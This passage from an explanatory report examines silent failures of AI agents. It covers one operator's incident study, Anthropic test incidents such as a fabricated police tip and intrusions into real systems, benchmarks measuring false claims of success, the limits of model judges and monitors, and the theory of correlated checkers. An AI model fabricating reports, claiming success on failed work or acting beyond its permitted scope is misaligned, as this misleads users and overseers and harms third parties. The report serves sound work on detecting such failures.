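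Wu reports that the errors went undetected for between 13 hours (the HEARTBEAT.md incident) and 60 days (the failed backup). The range is approximate, because the study also describes a nine-hour outage of the messaging gateway and the 67 empty checks, which ran for months.

In the eight incidents of the largest group, somebody had forgotten a step or a diagnostic tool didn't work. For example, nobody had added a new daily analysis job to the schedule, although the job was ready. Because it never ran, it wrote no log, and there was no error to find.

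In five incidents, software discarded an error or its explanation. In one, the evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". It failed because other jobs had used up the free quota at the backup model provider. The provider's response included this explanation, but it was lost as the error passed through three programs on its way to Wu.

Four more incidents came from wrong assumptions in the code. In one, a program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran for five days without its usual filter. Its tests passed because they put the file where the program expected it. Another incident came from a quirk of the operating environment, and in the last four the system sent invented content.

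Wu found that ordinary coding mistakes were noticed quickly, while the errors that went unnoticed longest arose between parts that each worked, such as the list of jobs and the schedule that was supposed to run them. This finding rests on only 22 incidents, so it is better treated as a hint about where to look than as an established pattern.

A person reading the output found about 70 percent of the failures. Typical clues were a missing analysis from the day before or a digest that looked shallow. The system's 4,286 software tests and 827 other automated checks kept passing during most of the incidents. Wu began spending half an hour a week reading the output as an ordinary user would, and continued to find more failures this way than the automated checks did.

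The comparison understates the tests' effectiveness, as Wu acknowledges, because failures they caught at once never became silent incidents. The 70 percent figure is more informative because it covers failures that had got past the tests, but it is a rough estimate and may reflect an unusually attentive owner. Wu also knew what to expect each day, whereas a customer who contacts a company's agent once a year has no earlier responses to compare with a poor one.

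A language model can do some of this reading. Wu added a daily job in which a model criticizes the previous day's output, and it found real problems, including a fabrication and two bugs in the job itself. The way the job sampled the output also led it to report wrongly that a message had been cut short.

### From a bad character to a "platform crisis"

The most elaborate fabrication was the report of a crisis at Hugging Face. It came from the nightly job, which reads about 290 notes in two stages. A model first picks out signals from the notes, and then a model looks for connections among the signals. Wu traced the failure step by step:

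1. Some text scraped from the web contained half of a two-part character code, the kind that computers use for emoji. Half a code is invalid on its own.
2. The program that was writing a request to the first model stopped when it reached this character, so it sent an incomplete request.
3. The program that passes requests to the model rejected this one with the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. The job printed the error on the same channel as its results, and the next program saved everything on that channel as signals.
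5. The second model received error messages where it expected signals, and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
6. The assistant delivered the analysis as a routine digest.

Wu suggests that a story about trouble at a platform was the most probable one for the second model to produce from error codes. The most important repair was adding three characters, ">&2", to the logging command. This sent the error messages to a separate channel and kept them out of the second model's input.

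Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into coherent output that fits the context but is false. A conventional program that stored error messages as signals would probably have printed them in the digest, where any reader would have seen that something was broken.

The other three fabrications were simpler. In one, the system had saved one of its own alerts in the chat history, and 36 minutes later the model answered an unrelated question with invented instructions for changing a privacy setting on the Mac. In another, a model inferred from a list of research papers related to Wu's project that the project had shipped, and it announced a release that had not happened. In the third, the model call for a weekly review failed, and a backup script collected leftover headings, presented them as the review and recorded that a model had written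 it. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

### Triggers, amplifiers and concealers

Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into three layers. The trigger is the outside event that starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is the lack of something that would have let people notice it. In the platform crisis, the trigger was the malformed character and the amplifier was the shared channel for errors and results. The concealer was probably the lack of any check comparing the finished digest with its sources.

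Fixing the trigger achieves little, because scraped text will always contain some new oddity. Wu reports that every failure that recurred had received only this kind of fix. In one case, someone added a missing line of code to one program, and two days later an automated tool left the same line out of eight others.

This is close to Reason's advice to deal with latent conditions because nobody can foresee the local triggers. The concealer is a useful addition, though, because Reason had little need to explain why people might fail to notice an accident like the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which was obvious to everyone aboard.

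### Checks that prevent repeats

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the automated checks already in place could have caught them. The checks could not have fully prevented any of the incidents, but they could have given a partial warning of two. Twelve of the 15 involved a kind of problem that no check had ever covered. Wu rated the checks added afterwards as at least half effective at blocking the same kind of failure for 13 of the 15. Wu concludes that audits are good at stopping repeats but poor at predicting new problems.

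The conclusion is plausible, but both numbers partly reflect how the incidents were chosen. Any failure the earlier checks caught in time would not have become a silent incident, so a score near zero was almost guaranteed. The later checks had an advantage because their designers already knew what they had to catch. Wu deliberately broke the system and confirmed that new checks worked, but this doesn't show how well they would catch a failure nobody has imagined.

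The study has other limits, most of which Wu acknowledges. It covers one system, and Wu, who wrote the paper, has a stake in that system as its designer and operator. Claude helped build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper. No independent reader classified the incidents. Outsiders can check the counts and dates in the public repository, but they would have to redo the classification to test it. The 60-day maximum covers only errors that someone eventually noticed, so others may have lasted longer.

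### The tip in the spam folder

Anthropic runs far more agents than Wu does, and its records are less detailed about each error. On 18 July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test in which it had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. Claude submitted a tip from an invented witness who had seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page gave no description. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

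According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in their tip records and confirmed that the notification email had gone to spam. They called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Both organizations had a record of the tip from the first night, but neither had looked at it.

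Anthropic did not find the tip through an alarm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other unintended actions, such as bypassing a fee to access data and running commands on somebody else's server. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of these actions came to light in a review of old transcripts that began in July. The reviewers started with cybersecurity tests and the most serious kinds of incident, which was reasonable but delayed the discovery of milder errors.

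An error can repeat while it goes unnoticed. Novaknown reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. If someone had noticed the first within a few weeks, Anthropic might have prevented the rest.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal. It did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of test runs affected, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Rijo reports that Anthropic's new tools blocked every case the company described. Like Wu's 13 out of 15, this result covers only failures that were already known.

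### An intrusion that the first search missed

The review of transcripts had begun with a more serious problem. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached real systems during safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and identified three such incidents the next day. Virtualization Review (2026) dates the earliest to April, so that one went unnoticed for about three months.

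In these tests, Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organizations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, while CyberScoop reported that two had not.

Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth intrusion, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months.

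The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The search passed a known-answer test by finding the four incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). The people who designed the search also knew what those four looked like. Using Claude as the reviewer adds a risk of correlated errors, since a model that mistook a real company for part of a simulation might make the same mistake when reading the transcript.

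### Worse answers that still looked like answers

An agent can also get worse because of faults in the infrastructure that runs its model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

The first bug sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. When it began on 5 August, it affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread work among its servers raised that share, which peaked at 16 percent two days later, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

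The other two faults affected the choice of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. A configuration mistake sometimes put odd characters or broken code into answers, which users could see. As Rootly explains, the third fault was an error in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. The error sometimes removed the most probable token from the list of candidates, so Claude had to pick a less likely one. The resulting sentence could still be readable, which made this fault harder to spot. The faulty processor core at Facebook was hard to spot for the same reason.

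Some users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. A hypothetical example shows why the early signal was weak. Suppose 1 percent of normal answers and 5 percent of degraded ones lead to a complaint. When 0.8 percent of answers are degraded, the overall complaint rate rises from 1 percent to only 1.03 percent. When 16 percent are degraded, it rises to 1.64 percent, which is much easier to detect.

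Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting. The results were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so an occasional bad token might not change the final score. The faults also overlapped and affected models and hardware differently, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Privacy rules generally kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. A complaint was therefore often the first sign of a problem and the only example engineers could examine.

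### What usage data would have shown

Many companies judge an agent mainly by usage data, such as the number of requests, completed tasks and reported errors. Neither Wu nor Anthropic published complete usage data for these incidents, so the table's last column is inferred from how each failure worked.

| Case | Time hidden | What usage data alone would probably have shown |
|---|---|---|
| HEARTBEAT.md (Wu) | 13 hours | A normal number of replies from the model, but none delivered to the user |
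| Failed backup (Wu) | 60 days | No change, because nobody was using the backup |
| Platform crisis (Wu) | Hours or days | A completed job and a delivered digest |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 72 days | A completed test task |
| January intrusion (Anthropic) | About 7 months | A completed test, plus unexpected internet traffic if anyone measured it |
| Degraded answers (Anthropic) | About 3 weeks before the investigation | Normal activity, perhaps with more repeated requests |

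The HEARTBEAT.md incident would have shown up in a count of delivered messages, but not in a count of the model's replies. A count of runs would also have revealed the analysis job that never ran, if someone had expected a number other than zero. Wu now has a program that compares the jobs that should exist with those on the schedule, so nobody has to remember to check. Counts help much less with the platform crisis or the police tip, because each would have been counted as completed work.

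### Dormant weaknesses and invented reports

Most of these incidents fit the latent-conditions account well. The gap between the job list and the schedule existed before it affected the new job. The compiler error existed before a change to Anthropic's code exposed it, and the internet connection was open before Claude attacked anything. In the police case, the latent condition was a set of instructions that allowed form submissions, and the active failure was the invented sighting. Someone could have found any of these weaknesses in advance with the right check, such as trying to load an ordinary web page on the test computer.

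Fewer of them involve an agent that makes a failure look healthy. The police tip was invented, but it didn't hide a fault in the test. It went unnoticed because nobody read the transcript. Of Wu's four fabrications, only the platform crisis and the weekly review hid a failed step, and a script was responsible for the review. Even the platform crisis depended on a latent condition, the shared channel for errors and results, which a reviewer could have found before the bad character arrived.

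Reading the output works well for catching a digest that is missing or shallow, but it may not be enough once such a report exists. The analysis of the Hugging Face crisis was neither missing nor shallow, so a reader with no reason to doubt it would have had to look up whether Hugging Face was actually in trouble.

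## Benchmark studies of silent agent errors

A reader who doubted Wu's digest would have had to look up whether Hugging Face was in trouble. A benchmark's designers establish the correct answer in advance. They build a simulated environment, such as an airline's booking database and a simulated customer, and write down what the database should contain if the agent does its job correctly. After each run, a program compares the database with that answer, so researchers can count even the failures that no customer would have reported.

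A benchmark can count silent errors accurately only if its designers' own answers are right. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) asked agents to write code for mechanical parts, such as washers and brackets, and measured the resulting shapes. Partway through, they found that some of their checks were too lenient. Stricter checks changed 18 of 519 verdicts from pass to fail and exposed 17 silent failures that the earlier checks had missed. The specification for one bracket also had two reasonable readings, so an engineer who graded the parts independently often disagreed with the automated grading of that bracket.

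### False claims of success

Advani's June 2026 study of false success draws on two benchmarks. One, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 of its 9,876 runs.

Advani searched the closing message of each failed run for specific phrases to separate false successes from honest failures. A run counted as a false success if the message claimed completion ("all set") and admitted no problem, as an honest failure if it only admitted a problem ("I cannot"), and as ambiguous if it did both or neither. A person also labeled 200 of the runs, and those labels matched the ones from the phrase search 91.5 percent of the time.

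By this method, 616 of the failures (36 percent) were false successes. The share was 45 to 48 percent in the airline and retail tasks but only 3 percent in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system's state independently. This check might well discourage false claims, since a customer whose phone still has no signal is unlikely to accept that the problem is fixed. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. The 3 percent is based on 15 cases from one kind of business, which also differs from the other two in other ways.

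The share of failures that were false successes also differed widely between models. It was 13 percent for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In Qwen's false successes, its written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

The other benchmark, AppWorld, gives agents tasks in personal apps, such as those for email, payments and music. An agent that finishes writes "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani didn't have to interpret any wording. Advani excluded two agent designs that wrote "success" whenever they finished, and runs that stopped without writing anything. That left 1,879 failed runs, and the agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8 percent). The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were already old at the time of the study.

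Newer models also make false claims, at least on hard tasks. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (September 2026) describes tests in which researchers disrupted websites while agents were using them. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return request to an online shop and received a forged success message. The agent declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

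Four of the six agents that read web pages as text declared completion in at least 99 percent of the disrupted runs, but 54 to 85 percent of the runs they declared complete had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in about 65 percent of their runs, and 55 and 58 percent of those, respectively, had failed. These rates are weak evidence of how agents perform on ordinary websites, because the researchers chose the disruptions to cause trouble.

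In the November 2026 study of mechanical parts, four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Max, made 156 attempts without measuring their parts and claimed completion in 98 percent of them. In 22 attempts (14.1 percent), the part looked valid and the agent called it complete, but the part failed at least one check. Rodrigues and colleagues then had their software reject any claim of completion until the agent had seen measurements of its final part. These silent failures fell to 5 in 156 attempts (3.2 percent).

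The measurements alone were less effective. In another 156 attempts, agents received the same measurements but could revise their code and claim completion without measuring the new part. Of these attempts, 14 failed silently.

An agent's reported confidence would not have been a good substitute. In its attempts without measurements, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported an average confidence of 0.99 but succeeded 36 percent of the time.

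### Language models as judges

Companies often ask a second language model to read an agent's transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Researchers usually score such a judge by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

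Advani tried five judge models with five sets of instructions on the customer service runs. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message hidden. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, did not help. Sonnet then scored 0.63, so a lack of information was probably not the main problem.

Advani blames the judges' trust in confident language. Among failed runs, three of the judges rated those with such language 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those in which the agent admitted failure. But confident closing messages cannot be the whole explanation, because hiding them raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64 and barely changed Llama 3.3's.

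A judge can also make the opposite error and call successful runs failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a Mistral model as a judge on the original τ-bench, an earlier version of the same customer service benchmark. The judge called 99 percent of the runs failures. It would have been right about nine times in ten, because 596 of the 660 runs had failed, but it could not pick out the 64 successes. Ranking the runs by the probability the judge gave for each verdict produced an AUROC of 0.43, no better than guessing. Naagarajan and Streif point out that a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off to a human as a failed one.

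Models that judge computer-use agents can still miss an agent's error when they have screenshots. *OSReward* (July 2026), a benchmark for such judges, includes a run in which a judge gave more weight to the agent's commentary than to the evidence on the screen. The task required a particular command, which never appeared in the terminal.

Advani's judges also did badly on AppWorld, where the best AUROC was 0.54, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The test contained only failed runs, and Advani scored the judges on whether they could tell false successes from honest failures. A perfect judge asked whether the agent had completed its task would therefore answer "no" every time and get an AUROC of 0.5.

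### Simple classifiers and their limits

Advani found that much simpler classifiers did better. They count words and word pairs in a transcript, give more weight to unusual ones, and learn from labeled examples which of them go with false success. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on customer service tasks outside their training data. On AppWorld, a similar classifier that used the sequence of requests to the apps reached 0.95. False successes there often consisted of repeated requests to read data, with none to change anything.

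The customer service classifier's 0.83 is the more useful result because that classifier had the harder task of distinguishing false successes from real ones. The AppWorld classifier, like the judges, sorted only failed runs, and an operator can already recognize an honest failure when the agent has written "fail".

An AUROC of 0.83 still means a lot of checking. Advani considered a company whose reviewers read the most suspicious 10 percent of runs. If 1,000 runs included about 70 false successes, the reviewers would read 100 runs and find about 50 of the false successes. The other 50 or so runs they read would be false alarms, and they would miss about 20 false successes.

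Advani reports that the best judge would have found 13 percent of false successes at the same review rate, compared with 72 percent for the classifier. This exaggerates the difference because nearly half of the runs in the judge's test were false successes. Even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of the false successes by reviewing a tenth of the runs. AUROC does not depend on how common false success is, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.64 is a fairer comparison.

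The classifiers also perform worse in new settings. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labeled false successes and 100 labeled honest failures from the new setting raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to 0.83 but lowered that of a more complex one. A company would need another way to label those examples, presumably by checking its database. Classifiers trained on conversations by models from 2024 scored about 0.7 on conversations by models from 2026.

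Naagarajan and Streif tested a detector that compares the text of a run with the text of successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer, but fell to 0.55 when a different model did, although the agent had not changed. The detector had partly depended on how the simulated customer wrote, and real customers write in many more ways than one language model does.

A detector based on the agent's internal activations, the numbers inside the model as it chooses each step, was more stable, scoring about 0.8 with either customer. But when Naagarajan and Streif left out every run in which a tool had reported an error, the score was only 0.62, and that test had just 73 failures and 62 successes. The method also requires access to these activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

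All of these methods look for signs that tend to accompany failure, without checking whether the refund exists. Advani recommends using classifiers to decide which runs to review first, and a direct comparison with the system's state when the stakes are higher.

### Editing a document and undoing the edit

A company could find a missing refund by querying a database, but much office work consists of editing documents, and no record shows what the result should be. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids the need for a reference answer for every edit by pairing each instruction with another that reverses it. If a model follows both correctly, the document returns to its original state, which a program can check. The paper's benchmark, DELEGATE-52, applies this method to real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, crystallography and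 music notation.

One task uses the accounts of a nonprofit organization. With an invented ledger of four entries, a round trip could go like this:

1. The ledger lists pizza for $120, train tickets for $80, a laptop for $640 and sandwiches for $45, in date order.
2. The model receives an instruction to split the ledger into separate files by expense category. It creates files for food, travel and equipment, but copies the price of the laptop as $460.
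3. In a new session, the model receives the three files and an instruction to merge them in date order. It does this correctly, and has no way to know that the laptop cost $640.
4. A program compares the result with the original ledger. Three of the four entries match, so the score would be 75 percent if every entry counted equally.

The real scoring programs are more elaborate. For example, the recipe program treats 200 grams and 0.2 kilograms of butter as the same amount but penalizes a change from 200 grams to 800.

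A round trip can miss errors in the first edit. If the model had put the sandwiches in the travel file but copied the entry correctly, merging the files by date would have restored the ledger. The score would have been 100 percent, even though the travel file's total was wrong. A low score doesn't show which of the two edits went wrong. A model could also get a perfect score by returning the document unchanged. To check how common this was, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 inspect about 12,400 edits, and it classified 94 percent of them as at least partial attempts at the task.

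An April 2026 study reported results for 19 models after ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9 percent of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 preserved 73.1 percent and GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5 percent. These three models lost about 25 percent on average, compared with about 50 percent across all 19. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the models preserved almost perfectly.

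Most of the loss happened in a few round trips, although the averages suggest a steady decline. Drops of at least 10 points in one round trip accounted for more than 80 percent of the total loss. Gemini had at least one such drop in 38 percent of its sequences, but only 6.5 percent of its sequences had one in the first round trip. Someone who carefully checked Gemini's work on one or two edits would probably have found nothing seriously wrong.

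The stronger models' errors were also harder to notice. Weaker models lost content mostly by deleting it, while the best models mostly altered content that was still there. A reader is more likely to notice a missing page than a wrong price, such as $460 for a laptop.

The benchmark's conditions differ from ordinary use in important ways. Nobody looked at the document between edits, each edit began in a new session, and few people would split and merge the same ledger several times. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), published in May after the original paper attracted attention, describes the benchmark as a stress test. The benchmark does not measure whether users got what they wanted.

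The models in the main experiment had no tools and had to write out the whole edited document. Giving them basic tools for editing files and running code lowered scores slightly, with GPT-5.4 falling from 71.5 to 68.3 percent. Microsoft Research cautions that this simple setup does not represent commercial products, which can add checks and specialized tools.

Some ordinary conditions would be harder than those in the main experiment, which used documents of a few thousand tokens, or several pages. In a separate test of document length, GPT-5.4 preserved 91 percent of documents with 1,000 tokens but only 60 percent of those with 10,000. Irrelevant files also lowered its score in the main experiment, which rose to 77.8 percent when they were removed.

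### Failures that raise no exception

*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which several agents divide up a task. About 75 percent of failures were silent, meaning that the system returned a non-empty answer without crashing or timing out. Nearly half of all failures were incomplete or vague answers, which a reader would often notice, and only 28 percent were wrong facts. A language model sorted the failures into these types, and other models given the same answers often sorted them differently. The agents used small models, such as GPT-4o mini.

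An error in code can be harder for a user to see. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (September 2026), Bai, Waseem and colleagues reported on agents that had to write or repair code with security problems. In one task, the original program ran a command built from outside input, so an attacker could have inserted their own commands. The agent limited the input length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous step in place. The program passed its tests because they used only harmless input.

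Bai and colleagues collected 1,030 valid runs from seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o mini. Automated security checks flagged 252 runs whose code had passed the functional tests, and a researcher who read the code confirmed 170 of them as silent failures. The agent had left out a necessary protection in 82 of these, added one that an attacker could bypass in 36, and introduced a new weakness in 52.

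The 170 cases are 16.5 percent of the runs, but this percentage does not estimate how often agents write insecure code. Bai and colleagues chose later tasks partly to find more examples of particular failures, and they did not read code that had passed the automated checks.

Some of the systems included a reviewer agent, and in the most common patterns of failure it approved the insecure code. As with Wu's software tests, the sample leaves out any weakness that a reviewer caught and the system fixed, so these approvals don't show that reviewers are useless.

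### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Some of these studies report silent failures as a share of all failures, others report them as a share of all attempts, and DELEGATE-52 measures how much content is lost.

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (MAESTRO), January 2026 | Failures with no explicit error | All failures | About 75% |
| Laban and colleagues, April 2026 | Content lost or altered | Original content, best three models after 20 interactions | About 25% |
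| Advani, June 2026, customer service | False successes | Failed runs | 36% |
| Advani, June 2026, AppWorld | False successes | Failed runs with an explicit status | 75.8% |
| *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, September 2026 | Failed runs by Claude Opus 4.7 | Disrupted runs that it declared complete | 55% |
| Bai and colleagues, September 2026 | Confirmed security flaws in code that passed its tests | Valid runs on selected tasks | 16.5% |
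| Rodrigues and colleagues, November 2026 | Faulty parts that agents called complete | Attempts without measurements | 14.1% |

The rate of false successes in AppWorld depends heavily on the denominator. The two agent designs that Advani kept made 3,510 runs in all. The 1,425 false successes are 41 percent of those runs, 71 percent of the 2,014 runs in which the agents wrote "success", and 75.8 percent of the failed runs with an explicit status.

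The silent share of an agent's failures can rise even as the agent improves. Suppose an agent fails 20 tasks in 100, five of them silently, and its developers then fix 12 of the obvious failures. The agent now fails only eight tasks, but the silent share has risen from 25 percent to 63 percent, although the number of silent failures is still five.

Definitions also vary. Naagarajan and Streif count a run as a silent failure even if the agent gives up and passes the customer to a human, which Advani would usually call an honest failure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (August 2026), a study of agents in business software, assigns each failure to a single type. About 10 percent of the failures were wrong changes to a record, sometimes accompanied by a report of success. That figure is not a rate of false success, because another 80 percent were problems with tools, and in some of those the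 agent also carried on as if its action had worked.

A customer who is told that a refund is on its way needs to know how often such messages are false. Advani does not report this rate for customer service, but if every successful run also ended with a claim of completion, about 7 percent of the claims were false (616 of 8,762). The AppWorld figure was 71 percent, but the tasks and models were different, so the comparison doesn't show that customer service agents are less prone to false claims.

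Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models than theirs in the table, and scores can change quickly. On DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5 percent of the content, while a version of GPT-4o from 16 months earlier preserved 14.7 percent. No comparable series of scores exists for false success.

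## Experiments on redundancy and voting

When a reviewer agent approves insecure code, as in the study by Bai and colleagues, an obvious response is to add a second reviewer. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors, and their misses are independent, only 1 percent of errors will get past both (0.1 × 0.1). A third such checker would cut that to 0.1 percent. Engineers tested this argument on ordinary software in the 1980s.

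### Two checkers that miss the same errors

Multiplying two checkers' miss rates gives the fraction of errors that both miss only if one checker's miss doesn't change the probability that the other misses the same error. If each checker misses a fraction p of errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then both miss a fraction p² + ρp(1 − p). The misses are independent when ρ = 0, and both checkers miss exactly the same errors when ρ = 1. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4 percent of errors.

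Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker misses 100. An independent second checker would catch 90 of those, but if the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.6, it catches only 36. The second checker still catches 90 percent of all 1,000 errors, so testing it alone would not reveal the correlation.

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that an imperfect AI can make a laboratory safer, assuming that the AI and the researcher miss hazards independently. If the researcher notices 80 percent of hazards and the AI notices 70 percent, Radpour calculates that both will miss 20% × 30% = 6 percent. If their misses had a correlation of 0.3, both would miss 11.5 percent. That is still much better than the 20 percent the researcher would miss alone, but the benefit of adding the AI falls from 14 percentage points to 8.5.

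Radpour expects a low correlation because language models don't get tired or bored. But tiredness doesn't explain every missed hazard. If a hazard is obscure, the researcher may never have learned about it and the model may have seen little text about it. The paper acknowledges that the most dangerous errors are correlated, such as when people defer to a wrong answer from the AI. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent. The study is better evidence than the multiplication because it measured how the doctors and the AI did together.

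### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The system runs the programs in parallel and uses the majority answer. Airbus used a similar idea on the A310 airliner, where two programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference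 program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed in 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. One condition in the specification depended on whether three points lay on a straight line. A program could test this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and zero if it is at an end. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake and another failed 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did. Using students from two universities didn't help, since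 the common faults Knight and Leveson analyzed all involved programs from both.

Voting still helped a lot. A single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, while groups of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once in a million.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They called its programming process casual, its acceptance tests inadequate and its problem too small. They also pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair.

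In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson noted that their programs were more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They argued that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA group had not tested independence, but a larger NASA-led experiment with 20 programs had tested it and confirmed Knight and Leveson's result. One of the critics, John Kelly, was a member of the NASA group.

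The reply is convincing about independence. But it can't rule out that a stricter process would make programs fail together less often, because nobody had compared two processes on the same problem. Knight and Leveson claimed only that their programs did not fail independently, and said that N-version programming might still be useful.

Mark Joseph, another critic, objected that Knight and Leveson had counted a voting system as failing whenever most of its programs failed, even if the programs gave different wrong answers. They replied that a system also fails if it produces no answer. That is right for an aircraft in flight, which needs an answer immediately. But Joseph's distinction matters to a company that wants to find silent errors, because a disagreement between programs reveals an error, so wrong answers go unnoticed only if they match.

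### Why separate work fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. In their model, each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. If someone picks two programs at random, the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is:

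E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the average failure rate squared, which would be the probability of both programs failing if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs. This variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice two programs picked this way will fail together more often than independent programs would.

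The same reasoning applies to checkers. Suppose that 80 percent of an agent's errors are easy to spot and two checkers never miss them. The other 20 percent are hard, and each checker independently misses half of those. Each checker misses 10 percent of all errors, so if their misses were independent across all errors, both would miss 1 percent. Instead, both miss 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 percent, which is the square of the average miss rate (0.01) plus the variance in the miss rate across errors (0.04). This happens because some errors are hard for both checkers to spot, even though neither influences the other and they share no special weakness.

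Eckhardt and Lee analyzed an invented but plausible distribution of difficulty across inputs, in which a single program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a system of five would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. With the varying difficulty, reaching that rate would take 17 programs.

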